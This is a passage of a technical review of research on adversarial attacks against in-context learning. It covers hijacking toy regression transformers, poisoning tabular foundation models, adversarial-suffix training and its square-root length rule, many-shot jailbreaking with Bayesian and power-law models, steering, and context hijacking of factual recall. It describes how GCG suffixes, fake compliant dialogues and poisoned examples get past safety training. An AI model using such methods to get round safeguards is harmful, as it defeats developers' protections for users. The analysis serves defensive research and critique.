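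The failed transfer is disputable evidence about how the larger models work. Anwar and colleagues conclude that GPT-2-style transformers do not perform one step of gradient descent. But von Oswald and colleagues had matched K-layer models to K steps, so their account did not imply that an eight-layer model performs only one. The poor transfer to least squares is evidence against many steps, because many steps of gradient descent converge on least squares, but an algorithm between one step and many would be consistent with both results. Anwar and colleagues also note that their tests cannot distinguish between different algorithms and one algorithm with different parameters. Von Oswald, an author of both papers, had warned in the first that linear models would explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

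### The existence prediction

The toy model's main prediction arguably came true. An attacker can hijack both the linear model and the GPT-2-style models through a single example, though for the GPT-2-style models the attacker has to search for the example instead of calculating it. This result may be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether to worry about altered examples.

The reply is correct, but the prediction was fairly safe. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had already hijacked in-context learning in real language models. They added an explanation of the weakness, but it covers only the linear model.

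The formula predicts the effect of prompt length better. It divides each example's contribution by M, so a fixed number of altered examples should matter less in a longer prompt, while a fixed share of them should matter about as much as before. The GPT-2-style models showed this pattern. Least squares would also produce it, so the result supports the idea that the models pool examples, but not specifically that they do so by gradient descent. Adding layers did not consistently make the models more robust.

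The toy model would have misled a developer most about adversarial training. The derivation works for any value of c except zero, so retraining cannot protect a linear model of this form. But adversarial training made the GPT-2-style models considerably more robust. After training against attacks that altered three examples, they also resisted attacks that altered seven, especially when the attacks changed x. (The next section covers a theorem on how far such protection extends.) Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to an ordinarily trained model worked about as well as 500,000 steps of adversarial training from scratch. Training against altered x values reduced accuracy on clean prompts slightly, and training against altered labels reduced it moderately.

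A toy model needs some nonlinearity to represent this kind of learning. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) analyses a toy version of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, in which a nonlinear gate follows a linear attention layer. Training makes the gate give more weight to examples that are close to the query and free of outliers, so the model can suppress corrupted ones. The weakness in the hijacking theorem therefore comes from removing the nonlinear parts and is not inherent to in-context learning.

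### Models for tables

Tabular foundation models are the real systems closest to the toy regression model. They are transformers that predict a missing entry in a table from the table's other rows. They receive labelled rows as their prompt and need no training on that table. Companies can run them directly on operational data, so anyone who can write to the table can alter the prompt.

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, on 30 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Replacing one row, in a table of up to 2,400, with a wrongly labelled copy of the query flipped 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three such copies flipped almost all of them, while correctly labelled copies flipped almost none. Accuracy on other queries hardly changed. Attacks that aim to lower overall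 accuracy have a much smaller effect. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the most damaging way of poisoning the labelled rows reduced TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.828.

Alparslan sees a similarity to the theorem of Anwar and colleagues, which holds for the existence of single-example attacks but not for the size of their effect. In the linear formula, with 20 features and 2,400 rows, changing the label on a copy of the query moves the prediction by less than 1% of that change. An attacker can compensate with a huge label, but not when the only labels are yes and no, so under the formula one row should be nearly harmless. Alparslan also trained conventional methods on the same altered tables. Logistic regression, the closest of these to the toy model, flipped in only 1.8% of cases, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, flipped in 98.7%.

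The altered row also works differently in TabPFN than in linear self-attention, where an altered label adds its own term and leaves every other example's weight unchanged. TabPFN makes its final decision by a weighted vote of the labelled rows. For the predictions that flipped, the altered row received 31% of the weight on average, too little to decide the vote alone, but the weight on unaltered rows whose label matched the wrong prediction rose from 11% to about 45%.

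Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, tested that property directly on five public tabular models by measuring whether changing one label alters the influence of the others. It did in all five, and much more than in untrained copies of the same architectures, so the interaction seems to develop in training. These models therefore lack the property that the hijacking derivation assumes. The assumption is still a decent approximation in normal use. When the researchers drew new labels from the same task, a formula with fixed weights explained a median of 72% of the variation in the predictions. The regression experiments give little reason to expect the same fit on labels that an attacker picks.

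### Language models

In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) attacked prompts that use a few labelled film reviews to show the model how to classify a new one. They wanted the model to call every new review positive. They used a gradient search to choose a few tokens to append to each example review, and left the correct labels unchanged. In the regression task, this corresponds to changing x but not y.

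Altering eight examples in the prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negative reviews in one dataset from 81% to zero, while altering two cut it only from 86% to 73%. Because the attack altered every example in the prompt, these results don't test the claim that altering one example is enough. Adding clean examples helped restore accuracy. On OPT-6.7B, an older model, a few of them raised accuracy on negative reviews from 2% to 56%. We would expect this if the model pools its examples, but many other explanations would also fit.

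Some attacks on in-context examples lower accuracy without forcing a particular answer. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), small changes to the text of the examples lowered in-context accuracy by up to 10% in tests that included GPT-4. *ICLShield* (2025) studies backdoors, in which a few poisoned examples make the model misbehave only when a trigger appears. Its theory assumes that the model learns two hidden concepts from the prompt, the task and the attack, and that their relative strength limits how well the attack can work. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still uses the gradient-descent account, treating harmful examples in a prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning on harmful data.

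None of these attacks came from solving the regression equation. The regression results would even lead to the wrong prediction about transfer. Attacks transferred poorly between the larger regression models, but *BAM-ICL*, a 2025 method that spreads small changes over the examples in a prompt, produced altered examples that transferred readily between language models.

One possible reason is that regression attacks have to meet a stricter standard of success. They have to make the model output an exact number, so an attack fails if a second model responds a little differently. An attack on a classifier only has to change the label. The derived attack did move the GPT-2-style models' predictions far from the correct answer, and some of those failures might have counted as successes if the attacker had only wanted a positive number instead of a negative one.

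## How long the attacks used in safety training must be

After adversarial training, Anwar and colleagues' GPT-2-style regression models resisted attacks that altered more examples than any they had trained against. If language models behave the same way, developers could save a lot of computing time, because searching for long adversarial suffixes is slow. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the regression task to predict how far the protection extends, and concludes that training against suffixes of about √M tokens is enough to defend against suffixes of M tokens.

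### A bounded attack

The attacker in the hijacking theorem could enter any number, but Fu and colleagues restrict the changes an attacker can make. A prompt begins with N clean examples of a hidden linear rule, followed by a suffix of M more. The attacker may move the input x of each suffix example by at most ε, but may not change its label. The attacker tries to push the prediction as far as possible from the correct answer, in either direction. The distance is limited because a real attacker has to choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

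The linear self-attention model takes one gradient descent step of size c. The suffix can shift the prediction in proportion to c and to the suffix's share of the examples, f = M/(N + M). Training can therefore limit the damage by making c smaller. But a smaller c reduces accuracy even without an attack, because the model predicts, on average, c times the correct value.

Ideally, adversarial training would find the parameters that minimise the average error under the worst possible attack. Fu and colleagues found this too hard to analyse, so they minimised a surrogate loss, a simpler formula that is never smaller than the original. Suppose that inputs have d independent, normally distributed entries and that ε = √d, about the length of a typical input. For long prompts, minimising the surrogate then amounts to minimising roughly

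(1 − c)² + d²f²c²

The first part is the error from underestimating the answer, and the second is the error from the attack. Their sum is smallest when c = 1/(1 + d²f²). When d²f² is large, c is proportional to 1/f², so a suffix with share f_test shifts the prediction by an amount proportional to f_test/f_train². If the attacker's share quadruples, the developer only has to double the share used in training to keep the shift the same, so the required training share grows with the square root of the attacker's share.

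Fu and colleagues express the result in lengths instead of shares. They prove that the error is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test²/M_train⁴)

where O means "up to a constant factor". The last term is N² times the fourth power of √M_test/M_train, and this ratio is what they take to language models. Training at length 20 and facing an attack of length 120 gives a ratio of 0.55. So does training at length 5 and facing an attack of length 7.5.

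### What the theorem proves

An upper bound limits how large the error can be, but it does not show that the error varies with √M_test/M_train or that training on shorter suffixes would fail.

This bound is also loose. Fu and colleagues measure error as half the squared difference from the correct answer. By that measure, a model that answered zero to every query would have an average error of d/2, whatever the suffix. The bound never falls below 2d, four times that error, so it cannot show that adversarial training produces anything better than a model that ignores its examples.

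With d = 20 and a suffix of 120 examples after 120 clean ones, the bound is about 2,970 without adversarial training, 295 after training at length 11 (roughly √120), and 40 after training at the full length of 120. Training on short attacks therefore helps a great deal in the toy model. But c falls from 0.85 without adversarial training to 0.25 at length 11 and 0.01 at length 120, so the best-protected model hardly uses its examples.

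The square-root rule also depends on N staying fixed. Suppose the clean part of the prompt and the suffix both grow a hundredfold, to 12,000 examples each. The rule then gives a training suffix length of 110, which is less than 1% of the training prompt and lowers c by only about 3%, so it gives almost no protection. If prompts grow along with attacks, the training suffixes have to grow in proportion too. The bound reflects this, since its last term still equals N² when M_train = √M_test.

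The gradual trade-off between training length and attack length comes partly from the surrogate, the simplification that made the proof possible. In the case with 120 clean examples, minimising the actual worst-case error instead would set c to exactly zero once the training suffixes reached 11 examples. The model would then be immune to suffixes of any length, but also useless.

### The analogy with language models

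Fu and colleagues give three reasons to think that the result carries over to jailbreaks. The first is that in-context examples resemble tokens. A token written as a list of zeros with a single 1 is a vector like x, and the token after it serves as the label. In text, however, that next token is also the next input, so an attacker who rewrites a suffix changes the "labels" too, which the attacker can't do in the toy model. Linear self-attention also ignores the order of its examples, whereas Eddoubi and colleagues found that the position of GCG's tokens matters in language models.

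They next argue that choosing an adversarial token resembles moving an example. Replacing a padding token with any other token moves its vector by a distance of √2, so every replacement stays within a fixed radius. But the toy attacker can move in any direction, including the worst one, while a real attacker has only one possible move per token in the vocabulary. A real attacker also has to search for good tokens. Fu and colleagues gave GCG the same number of search steps at every suffix length, so long suffixes may fall further short of the best possible attack than short ones.

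Finally, they argue that both kinds of training are meant to make a model robust by exposing it to hostile inputs. They acknowledge that a jailbreak is meant to produce specific harmful content, whereas their toy attack is meant to produce any error. A more serious difference is how the model should respond. In regression the right answer depends on the examples, so a model that ignores them loses accuracy, but a chatbot should refuse a harmful request whatever suffix follows it. The chatbot could learn to ignore gibberish or to treat it as a sign of an attack, and either habit might carry over from short suffixes to long ones without any square-root relationship between their lengths.

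### The experiments

Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes, using six training lengths from 5 to 50 tokens. They then attacked the trained models at eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens, which gave 48 combinations of training and attack length for each model and attack. The test set had 100 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model classified any of ten replies to a request as harmful.

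Training on attacks of length 20 reduced attack success rates by at least 30% in every setting, including against attacks six times as long. On Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours at length 50. The trained models also remained useful. A judge preferred their answers to those of an older OpenAI model about half the time or more. The toy model has no equivalent of this result, because it can become more robust only by responding less to its prompt. The language models were trained on batches made up mostly of ordinary requests, which helped keep them useful.

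As evidence for the formula, Fu and colleagues report the correlation between the success rate and √M_test/M_train. For GCG, the attack used in training, it exceeds 0.7 on all five models. For attacks that the models had not trained against, the results are mixed, as these two models show:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| BEAST | 0.26 | 0.58 |
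| GCQ | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| AmpleGCG | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| Zhu's AutoDAN | −0.12 | 0.16 |

Fu and colleagues attribute the weak results for the last two attacks to the success of the training, which reduced most of the attacks' success rates to nearly zero and left little variation to explain. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to BEAST on Llama-3, which still succeeded on 4–21% of requests after training at length 20, depending on the length of the attack.

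The choice of training attack does not seem to matter much. When Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B against BEAST instead, the correlations for GCG were 0.91 and 0.88.

Two other attacks use no adversarial suffix. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request, and DeepInception wraps it in a role-play. Training on suffixes of length 5 cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 84% to 53%, but longer training suffixes brought little further benefit, and at length 50 the rate was 55%. DeepInception's rate on the same model fell from 76% to 39% at length 5, 15% at length 10 and zero at length 20. Suffix training evidently teaches models something about refusing that doesn't depend on suffixes, and the toy model cannot represent this effect.

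### The square root and its rivals

A high correlation with the predicted ratio is weak evidence for the square root. Any quantity that rises with the length of the attack and falls with the length used in training would probably correlate with success too. Fu and colleagues cite earlier findings that longer adversarial prompts are more effective, and they call it reasonable to expect that longer training prompts give more protection. Their significance tests check only whether the ratio correlates with success. The tests also overstate the amount of evidence, because the 48 points for each model and attack come from only six trained versions of the model.

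The theory makes a more specific prediction, that different pairs of lengths with the same ratio should give similar success rates. A direct test would compare such pairs, or check whether √M_test/M_train fits better than M_test/M_train or some other formula. The paper and its appendix contain no such comparison, but they include enough results for Vicuna-13B, a larger model, to attempt a small comparison. The table gives GCG's success rate in per cent.

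| Attack length | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92 | 94 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| Trained at length 5 | 11 | 19 | 30 | 53 | 55 | 67 | 70 | 68 |
| Trained at length 20 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The ratio √M_test/M_train predicts success rates fairly well here. It is the same for training at 5 and attacking at 5 as for training at 20 and attacking at 80, and the success rates are 11% and 6%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 requests. At a ratio of 0.55, the rates are 7% after training at 20 and somewhere between 11% and 19% after training at 5. The simple ratio M_test/M_train is a worse predictor. It is 4 both for training at 5 and attacking at 20 and for training at 20 and attacking at 80, but the success rates are 30% and 6%.

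Over all 16 results for the trained models, the correlation with success is 0.97 for √M_test/M_train, 0.90 for M_test/M_train and 0.78 in magnitude for the training length alone. But the correlation is also 0.97 if the logarithm of M_test replaces its square root. If attack suffixes grew from 120 tokens to 12,000, training suffixes would have to be ten times as long to keep the same protection under the square-root formula, but only about twice as long under the logarithmic one. The results also cover only two training lengths, so they are weak evidence of how protection depends on M_train.

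At longer training lengths the predicted pattern mostly disappears. According to the formula, a model trained at length 20 should become more vulnerable as attacks lengthen, but Vicuna-13B did not. On Llama-3-8B, after training at length 30, GCG's success rate fell from 11% with 5-token suffixes to 1% with 120-token ones. A floor set by the bound's other terms could explain why vulnerability didn't rise on Vicuna-13B, but not why it fell on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, BEAST's average success rate was higher after training at length 30 (18%) than at length 20 (10%). The high correlations for GCG therefore probably depend heavily on the models trained at the shortest lengths.

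Success rates can also stay flat as attacks get longer for reasons unrelated to training length. Fu and colleagues compared their models with versions protected by Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts harmful outputs inside the model without training on adversarial suffixes. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate against this defence stayed between 20% and 28% at every attack length.

### Later theory

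No one seems to have independently replicated the language-model experiments, and later theory has mostly addressed other questions. *Impact of Positional Encoding* (2025) relates the robustness of in-context regression to attack strength and context length. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies classification rather than regression.

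*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) addresses length more directly, with a theorem about a defence that adjusts a model's internal representations at a chosen set of suffix positions. The guarantee covers attacks confined to those positions, and the paper shows that defending only the last position does not generally stop hostile information from earlier ones. This guarantee is narrower than the square-root rule but does not contradict it, because an attack outside the guarantee may still fail.

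*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) is the most direct follow-up. It studies continuous adversarial training, which alters a prompt's embeddings directly and so avoids the slow search for tokens. In its toy model, training perturbs every example in the prompt, so there is no training length to vary and the work does not retest the square-root relationship. Its bound on the error grows with M, whereas the earlier bound grows with M². The smaller power is hard to reconcile with the attack, because the attack causes a shift proportional to M and the error depends on the square of that shift.

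The new theory also implies that a model is more robust if its embedding matrix, which converts tokens into embeddings, stretches all directions by similar amounts. Fu and Wang added a penalty for uneven stretching and compared the result with ordinary continuous training. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with little loss of usefulness. On Vicuna-7B, the model became much more useful, but all six attacks succeeded more often. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the new method also weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1 instead of 0.5. Changing the penalty's strength had no consistent effect.

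Both versions of continuous training took 13 to 18 minutes on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 9 to 20 hours for suffix training in the earlier paper, although the hardware may have differed. If continuous training protects models as well as suffix training does, developers will have little reason to save time by shortening training suffixes.

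## Many demonstrations in one prompt

Even the longest suffixes in those experiments are much shorter than a many-shot jailbreak, which can fill tens of thousands of tokens. The attacker writes a fake conversation in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, then puts the real request at the end. The attack needs no gradients and usually gets stronger with more examples. Several theorists explain this improvement by treating a language model as a mixture of behaviours and each example as evidence about which behaviour should come next.

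### Prior odds and evidence

Suppose that a model mixes two components, one that refuses harmful requests and one that complies. The prior is the weight of the compliant component before the model reads the prompt. Each example then changes the weights by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of the compliant component by an evidence ratio. This ratio is the probability of the example under the compliant component divided by its probability under the refusing one. With prior p and the same ratio R for every example, the odds after n examples are

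Rⁿ · p/(1 − p)

If the compliant component has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and the ratio is 2, its odds start at 1 to 9,999 and double with each example, so they are about even after 13. Its weight is 0.3% after 5 examples, 9% after 10, 45% after 13 and 99% after 20. Someone who tested the model with only five examples would see almost no effect.

If safety training makes the prior 100 times lower, the attacker needs fewer than seven more examples. Another factor of 100 adds the same number. To keep the odds below even after 256 examples, the developer would need a prior below about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Lowering the evidence ratio helps the developer much more. With the original prior and a ratio of 1.1, the attacker needs about 97 examples, and with a ratio of 1, no number of examples is enough.

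On this account, therefore, training that changes only the prior delays the attack, while training that removes the evidence in the examples can stop it. The account does not show which of these effects safety training has on real models.

### Two existence theorems

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the mixture idea into a theorem. In their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for a behaviour such as politeness. They assume that a model contains an ill-behaved component with prior α, whose average score is at most some negative number γ whatever the prompt. They also assume that sentences written by this component supply evidence for it, averaging at least β per sentence on a logarithmic scale. An attacker can then bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε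 with a prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. An evidence ratio of 2 corresponds to β = 0.69, so with a prior of 1 in 10,000 and ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 19 sentences.

Further theorems show how some common defences lengthen the necessary attack. A protective system prompt adds an amount roughly proportional to its own length. Choosing the best-behaved of n replies adds only (log n)/β sentences. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more.

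Any probability distribution can be split into two components, so the theorem depends mainly on what it assumes about the ill-behaved component. Training could violate these assumptions. If a developer trains a model to refuse after a long run of harmful examples, such runs become more likely under the well-behaved component too, so they stop being evidence against it.

Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and gave the original model prompts sampled from the copy. A curve fitted to the original's responses implied a turning point at about three sentences, close to where its behaviour did change. The estimate came from the model's response to the attack itself, so it is a fit rather than a prediction. The fitted β was about 20, which means that each sentence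 multiplied the odds by nearly 500 million, a rate at which an attack would not need hundreds of examples.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, studied attacks that reword a request. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is the information requested, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. Su and colleagues assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating them, and that the attacker can find queries that move the model's output distribution a distance ε towards harmful answers. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

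1 − γₛ · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of possible answers, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a grows with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The factor γₛ measures how heavily training has concentrated models in the safest region. With about a million possible answers, an ε of only 0.01 adds 10 to the value inside Φ, which brings Φ very close to 1. But if γₛ is large enough, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

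Neither theorem identifies a specific attack that a developer could test for. Wolf and colleagues construct the prompts in their proof by sampling from a component that nobody can isolate. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can find effective rewordings, and they leave attacks through in-context examples to future work. They used their theory to propose a change to safety training, which lowered the average attack success rate on one benchmark from 42% to 37%. The reduction ranged from about 2 to 10 percentage points depending on the attack, and the theorem doesn't explain why it varied.

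### The many-shot experiments of 2024

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all long superseded. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on the tasks tested, while 256 worked consistently. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give harmful answers to questions about traits such as psychopathy.

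Wolf and colleagues arguably predicted this. Their theorem, published before long prompts became common, implied that longer prompts full of bad behaviour would defeat a model's training. However, other researchers described versions of this attack with a few examples in 2023, so only the effect of scale was new. The theorem also gave no reason to expect demonstrations to work better than role-play or adversarial suffixes.

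The choice of examples mattered as well as their number. Examples about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 help with deception, but examples from a mixture of other harmful topics did. A model with only two components cannot represent this difference. With more components, examples on a single topic could favour a component that complies only on that topic, while varied examples could favour one that complies with everything.

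Anil and colleagues found that the average negative log-probability of a harmful reply followed a power law in the number of examples n:

C · n^(−α) + K

The exponent α is unrelated to Wolf and colleagues' prior. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with C setting its height and α its slope. Harmless in-context tasks followed the same pattern. Anil and colleagues showed that two simplified attention mechanisms can produce power laws, but did not test whether real models use either. A later section covers power laws over repeated attempts.

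In the simple Bayesian model with an evidence ratio of 2, the compliant component's weight rises from 10% to 90% in just over six examples, whatever the prior. But Claude 2.0's rate of harmful replies was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Either each example supplies very little evidence, or later examples add less than earlier ones.

Ordinary safety training raised C but did not reduce α. Anil and colleagues then trained models on attacks with up to ten examples and tested them on attacks with up to 30. This also changed C but not α, so they concluded that such training only increases the number of examples an attack needs to succeed.

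The two formulas give different delays for what looks like a change in the prior alone. Suppose training reduces the initial probability of a harmful reply from 1% to 0.01%, which doubles its negative log-probability. In the Bayesian example, the number of examples needed for even odds roughly doubles, from about 7 to 13. Under a power law with α = 0.5 and K = 0, the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach any given success rate. A developer deciding how long a prompt to allow would need to know which formula is right.

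### Fitting the Bayesian curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared the formulas directly in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. Their Bayesian law has parameters for the prior, the probability each component gives to the examples, and how much the model updates on each example. Theorists had developed the Bayesian account to explain how models learn ordinary tasks from examples, so by the use-novelty test it deserves some credit for implying the attack.

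They first trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on artificial text from five random sources in equal proportions. The priors they recovered from the models' behaviour were roughly equal, as they should have been. This check is useful because a formula can fit a curve well even if its parameters correspond to nothing in the model.

The table gives each law's typical error as a fraction of the average probability being predicted. The figures for forecasts from 10% and 20% of the curve are averages over the five model sizes that Arora and colleagues list.

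| Test | Bayesian law | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial text, fit to the whole curve | 0.0279 | 0.0274 |
| Artificial text, forecast from the first 5% | 0.0493 | 0.0621 |
| Artificial text, forecast from the first 10% | 0.0439 | 0.0415 |
| Artificial text, forecast from the first 20% | 0.0347 | 0.0342 |
| Artificial text after supervised fine-tuning, fit | 0.0704 | 0.0695 |
| Seven instruction-tuned language models, fit | 0.1628 | 0.1675 |

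The Bayesian law forecasts better from the first 5% of the curve, but this advantage disappears with slightly more data. For real language models, the only evidence is how well the laws fit the data, and most differences between the laws are not statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

They also used the small models to imitate safety training. They fine-tuned them on one of the five sources to suppress the other four, then tried to bring those back with examples. Light fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, and the suppressed sources re-emerged. Heavier fine-tuning also reduced what the models could recover from examples, and larger models needed more of it. A second training method, which contrasts preferred with rejected text, impaired the models on all five sources, including the favoured one. Even in the toy setting,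 then, fine-tuning changes only the prior if there is little of it. (The section on artificial grammars examines what fine-tuning leaves intact.)

Arora and colleagues tested Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on reasoning questions, personality questions and a new set of many-shot jailbreaks. For the jailbreaks, they measured only the probability that a reply would open with a stock phrase of compliance. The Bayesian law's error on these ranged from 0.19 to 1.21, so in the worst cases it exceeded the average probability. The other laws did about as badly on most models, which suggests that noisy data caused part of the error.

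Finally, Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and concluded that tuning "merely" lowers the prior of harmful behaviour. But the fitted values in their appendix are not what a change in the prior alone would look like. For three harmful personality traits, the parameter for updating per example fell to between 24% and 42% of its earlier value. Each component's probability for its own answers rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. For the jailbreak data, the updating parameter more than doubled. Parameters can compensate for one another in a fit, so these values don't show exactly what tuning changed.

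### Shifting the prior by steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tried to change the prior directly. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards a concept. In their model, the log odds of the unwanted behaviour are

a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

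where m is the strength of the steering, b is the original log prior odds and N is the number of examples. The other letters are constants to be fitted. Steering should therefore move the whole curve left or right, and its effect on the log odds should simply add to that of the examples. This additive effect was a new prediction, whereas the S-shaped response to examples was already known.

Bigelow and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and beliefs, using up to 128 examples. Their predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data, and at 0.97 with the number of examples needed to make the unwanted behaviour more likely than not. They also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. This is better evidence than fitting a curve to a known attack, because the researchers varied one quantity in the theory and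 the model's behaviour changed as expected.

The held-out data, however, were steering strengths left out of the fit, so the correlations do not show that the formula can predict the effect of a longer prompt from the effects of shorter ones. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and in some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Getting a model to answer "yes" to a statement typical of psychopaths is also very different from getting it to write harmful instructions.

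Bigelow and colleagues included the exponent 1 − α because earlier work had found that in-context learning slows down. Under Bayes' rule, independent and equally informative examples would give α = 0, and a larger α makes the evidence grow more slowly. Safety training that lowers the prior then increases the number of examples an attacker needs by a larger factor. In the opening example, a prior 100 times lower made the attacker use 1.5 times as many examples. With α = 0.5, the factor would be 2.25.

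### Defences on newer models

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later disputed the claim that fine-tuning cannot change the slope. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. On four datasets of harmful requests or insults, the slope became much flatter and often disappeared. Attacks with the maximum number of examples (48 on most datasets) often worked on the original model but almost never on the trained one. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests.

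The difference from Anil and colleagues' result may come from the length of the training attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the dataset, and tested on up to 48. Anil and colleagues tested on up to three times as many examples as they trained on. On one dataset the slope stayed negative after training, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They could not test this projection because a prompt that long did not fit in the context they used.

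In Bayesian terms, a flatter slope means the training reduced the evidence in each example. The mixture theory allows for this, but a flatter slope undermines the argument that safety training can only postpone the attack. Removing the standard markers for user and assistant turns from the attacker's text also flattened the slope on most datasets. Anil and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing these markers affected only the height of the curve.

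Developers can also add text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues tested this against a 205-example attack that succeeded 61% of the time. Demonstrations of refusal at the start of the prompt reduced the rate only to 54%, but warnings at both the start and the end reduced it to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that placing one example of a refused request after the attacker's question substantially reduces the success of many-shot and related attacks, in tests that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

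These results fit poorly with the simple Bayesian formula. The formula ignores the order of examples, so a refusal should have the same effect at the start of the prompt as at the end. One refusal also should not outweigh many harmful examples unless it supplies far more evidence than each of them. The two papers used different models and attacks, so a direct test would have to move the same refusal to different positions within the same prompt.

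As evidence for its gradient-descent account, the 2026 paper reports measurements from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In both, the internal representation of a harmful request moved steadily towards that of harmless ones as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. But a gradual change in belief could produce the same movement. The paper's formula also averages the updates over the examples, so adding more examples of the same kind should not increase the shift, but the measured shift did increase.

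In these models, each token attends only to earlier text, so a refusal added after the attacker's question cannot change the question's representation. The paper is therefore wrong to explain the defence by claiming that the refusal moves this representation back towards safety. The refusal can still influence the reply, because the model processes it before answering, so the defence may work for a reason that neither theory gives. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too far behind today's leading models to show whether those models still need the defence.

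## Factual recall misled by context

The jailbreaks in the previous section fill the prompt with harmful examples, but a prompt can also mislead a model without containing anything harmful or false. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". If the prompt first states, correctly, that the tower is not in Chicago, GPT-2 answers "Chicago". Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, call this context hijacking. It could affect any system that adds retrieved documents to its prompts, even one that filters out false statements.

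### True sentences and wrong answers

Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-2, two small Gemma models and LLaMA-2-7B. LLaMA-2 gave the wrong city only after eight repetitions of the sentence about Chicago. The instruction-tuned Gemma model did so only when the prompt included an extra sentence about the Chicago River.

They then used CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 factual prompts that each come with a true and a false answer. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, even if another answer was more likely than both. Telling the model not to think of the false answer raised the success rate, and repeating the instruction up to five times raised it further. True sentences denying the false answer had a similar effect. For questions about languages, naming a country was enough. Mentioning France made "French" more likely, so the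 models were doing more than copying words from the prompt.

### Recall by association

To explain how context can mislead factual recall, Jiang and colleagues invented a task called latent concept association. Each token stands for one combination of m yes-or-no concepts, so there are 2ᵐ tokens. The researchers pick a hidden token as the answer and fill the prompt with tokens that tend to share most of its concepts, plus some random ones. The model must name the answer. Similarly, "capital" and "France" are both associated with Paris, although neither means Paris.

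A transformer with one attention layer can provably solve the task. In the proof's construction, attention gives every token the same weight, so it only counts tokens. The value matrix, which determines what attention passes on from each token, acts as the memory. It maps each token to its neighbours, the tokens that differ from it in exactly one concept, so a candidate's score is the share of the prompt's tokens that are its neighbours. With at least three concepts and no random tokens, a long enough prompt makes the error rate as small as desired.

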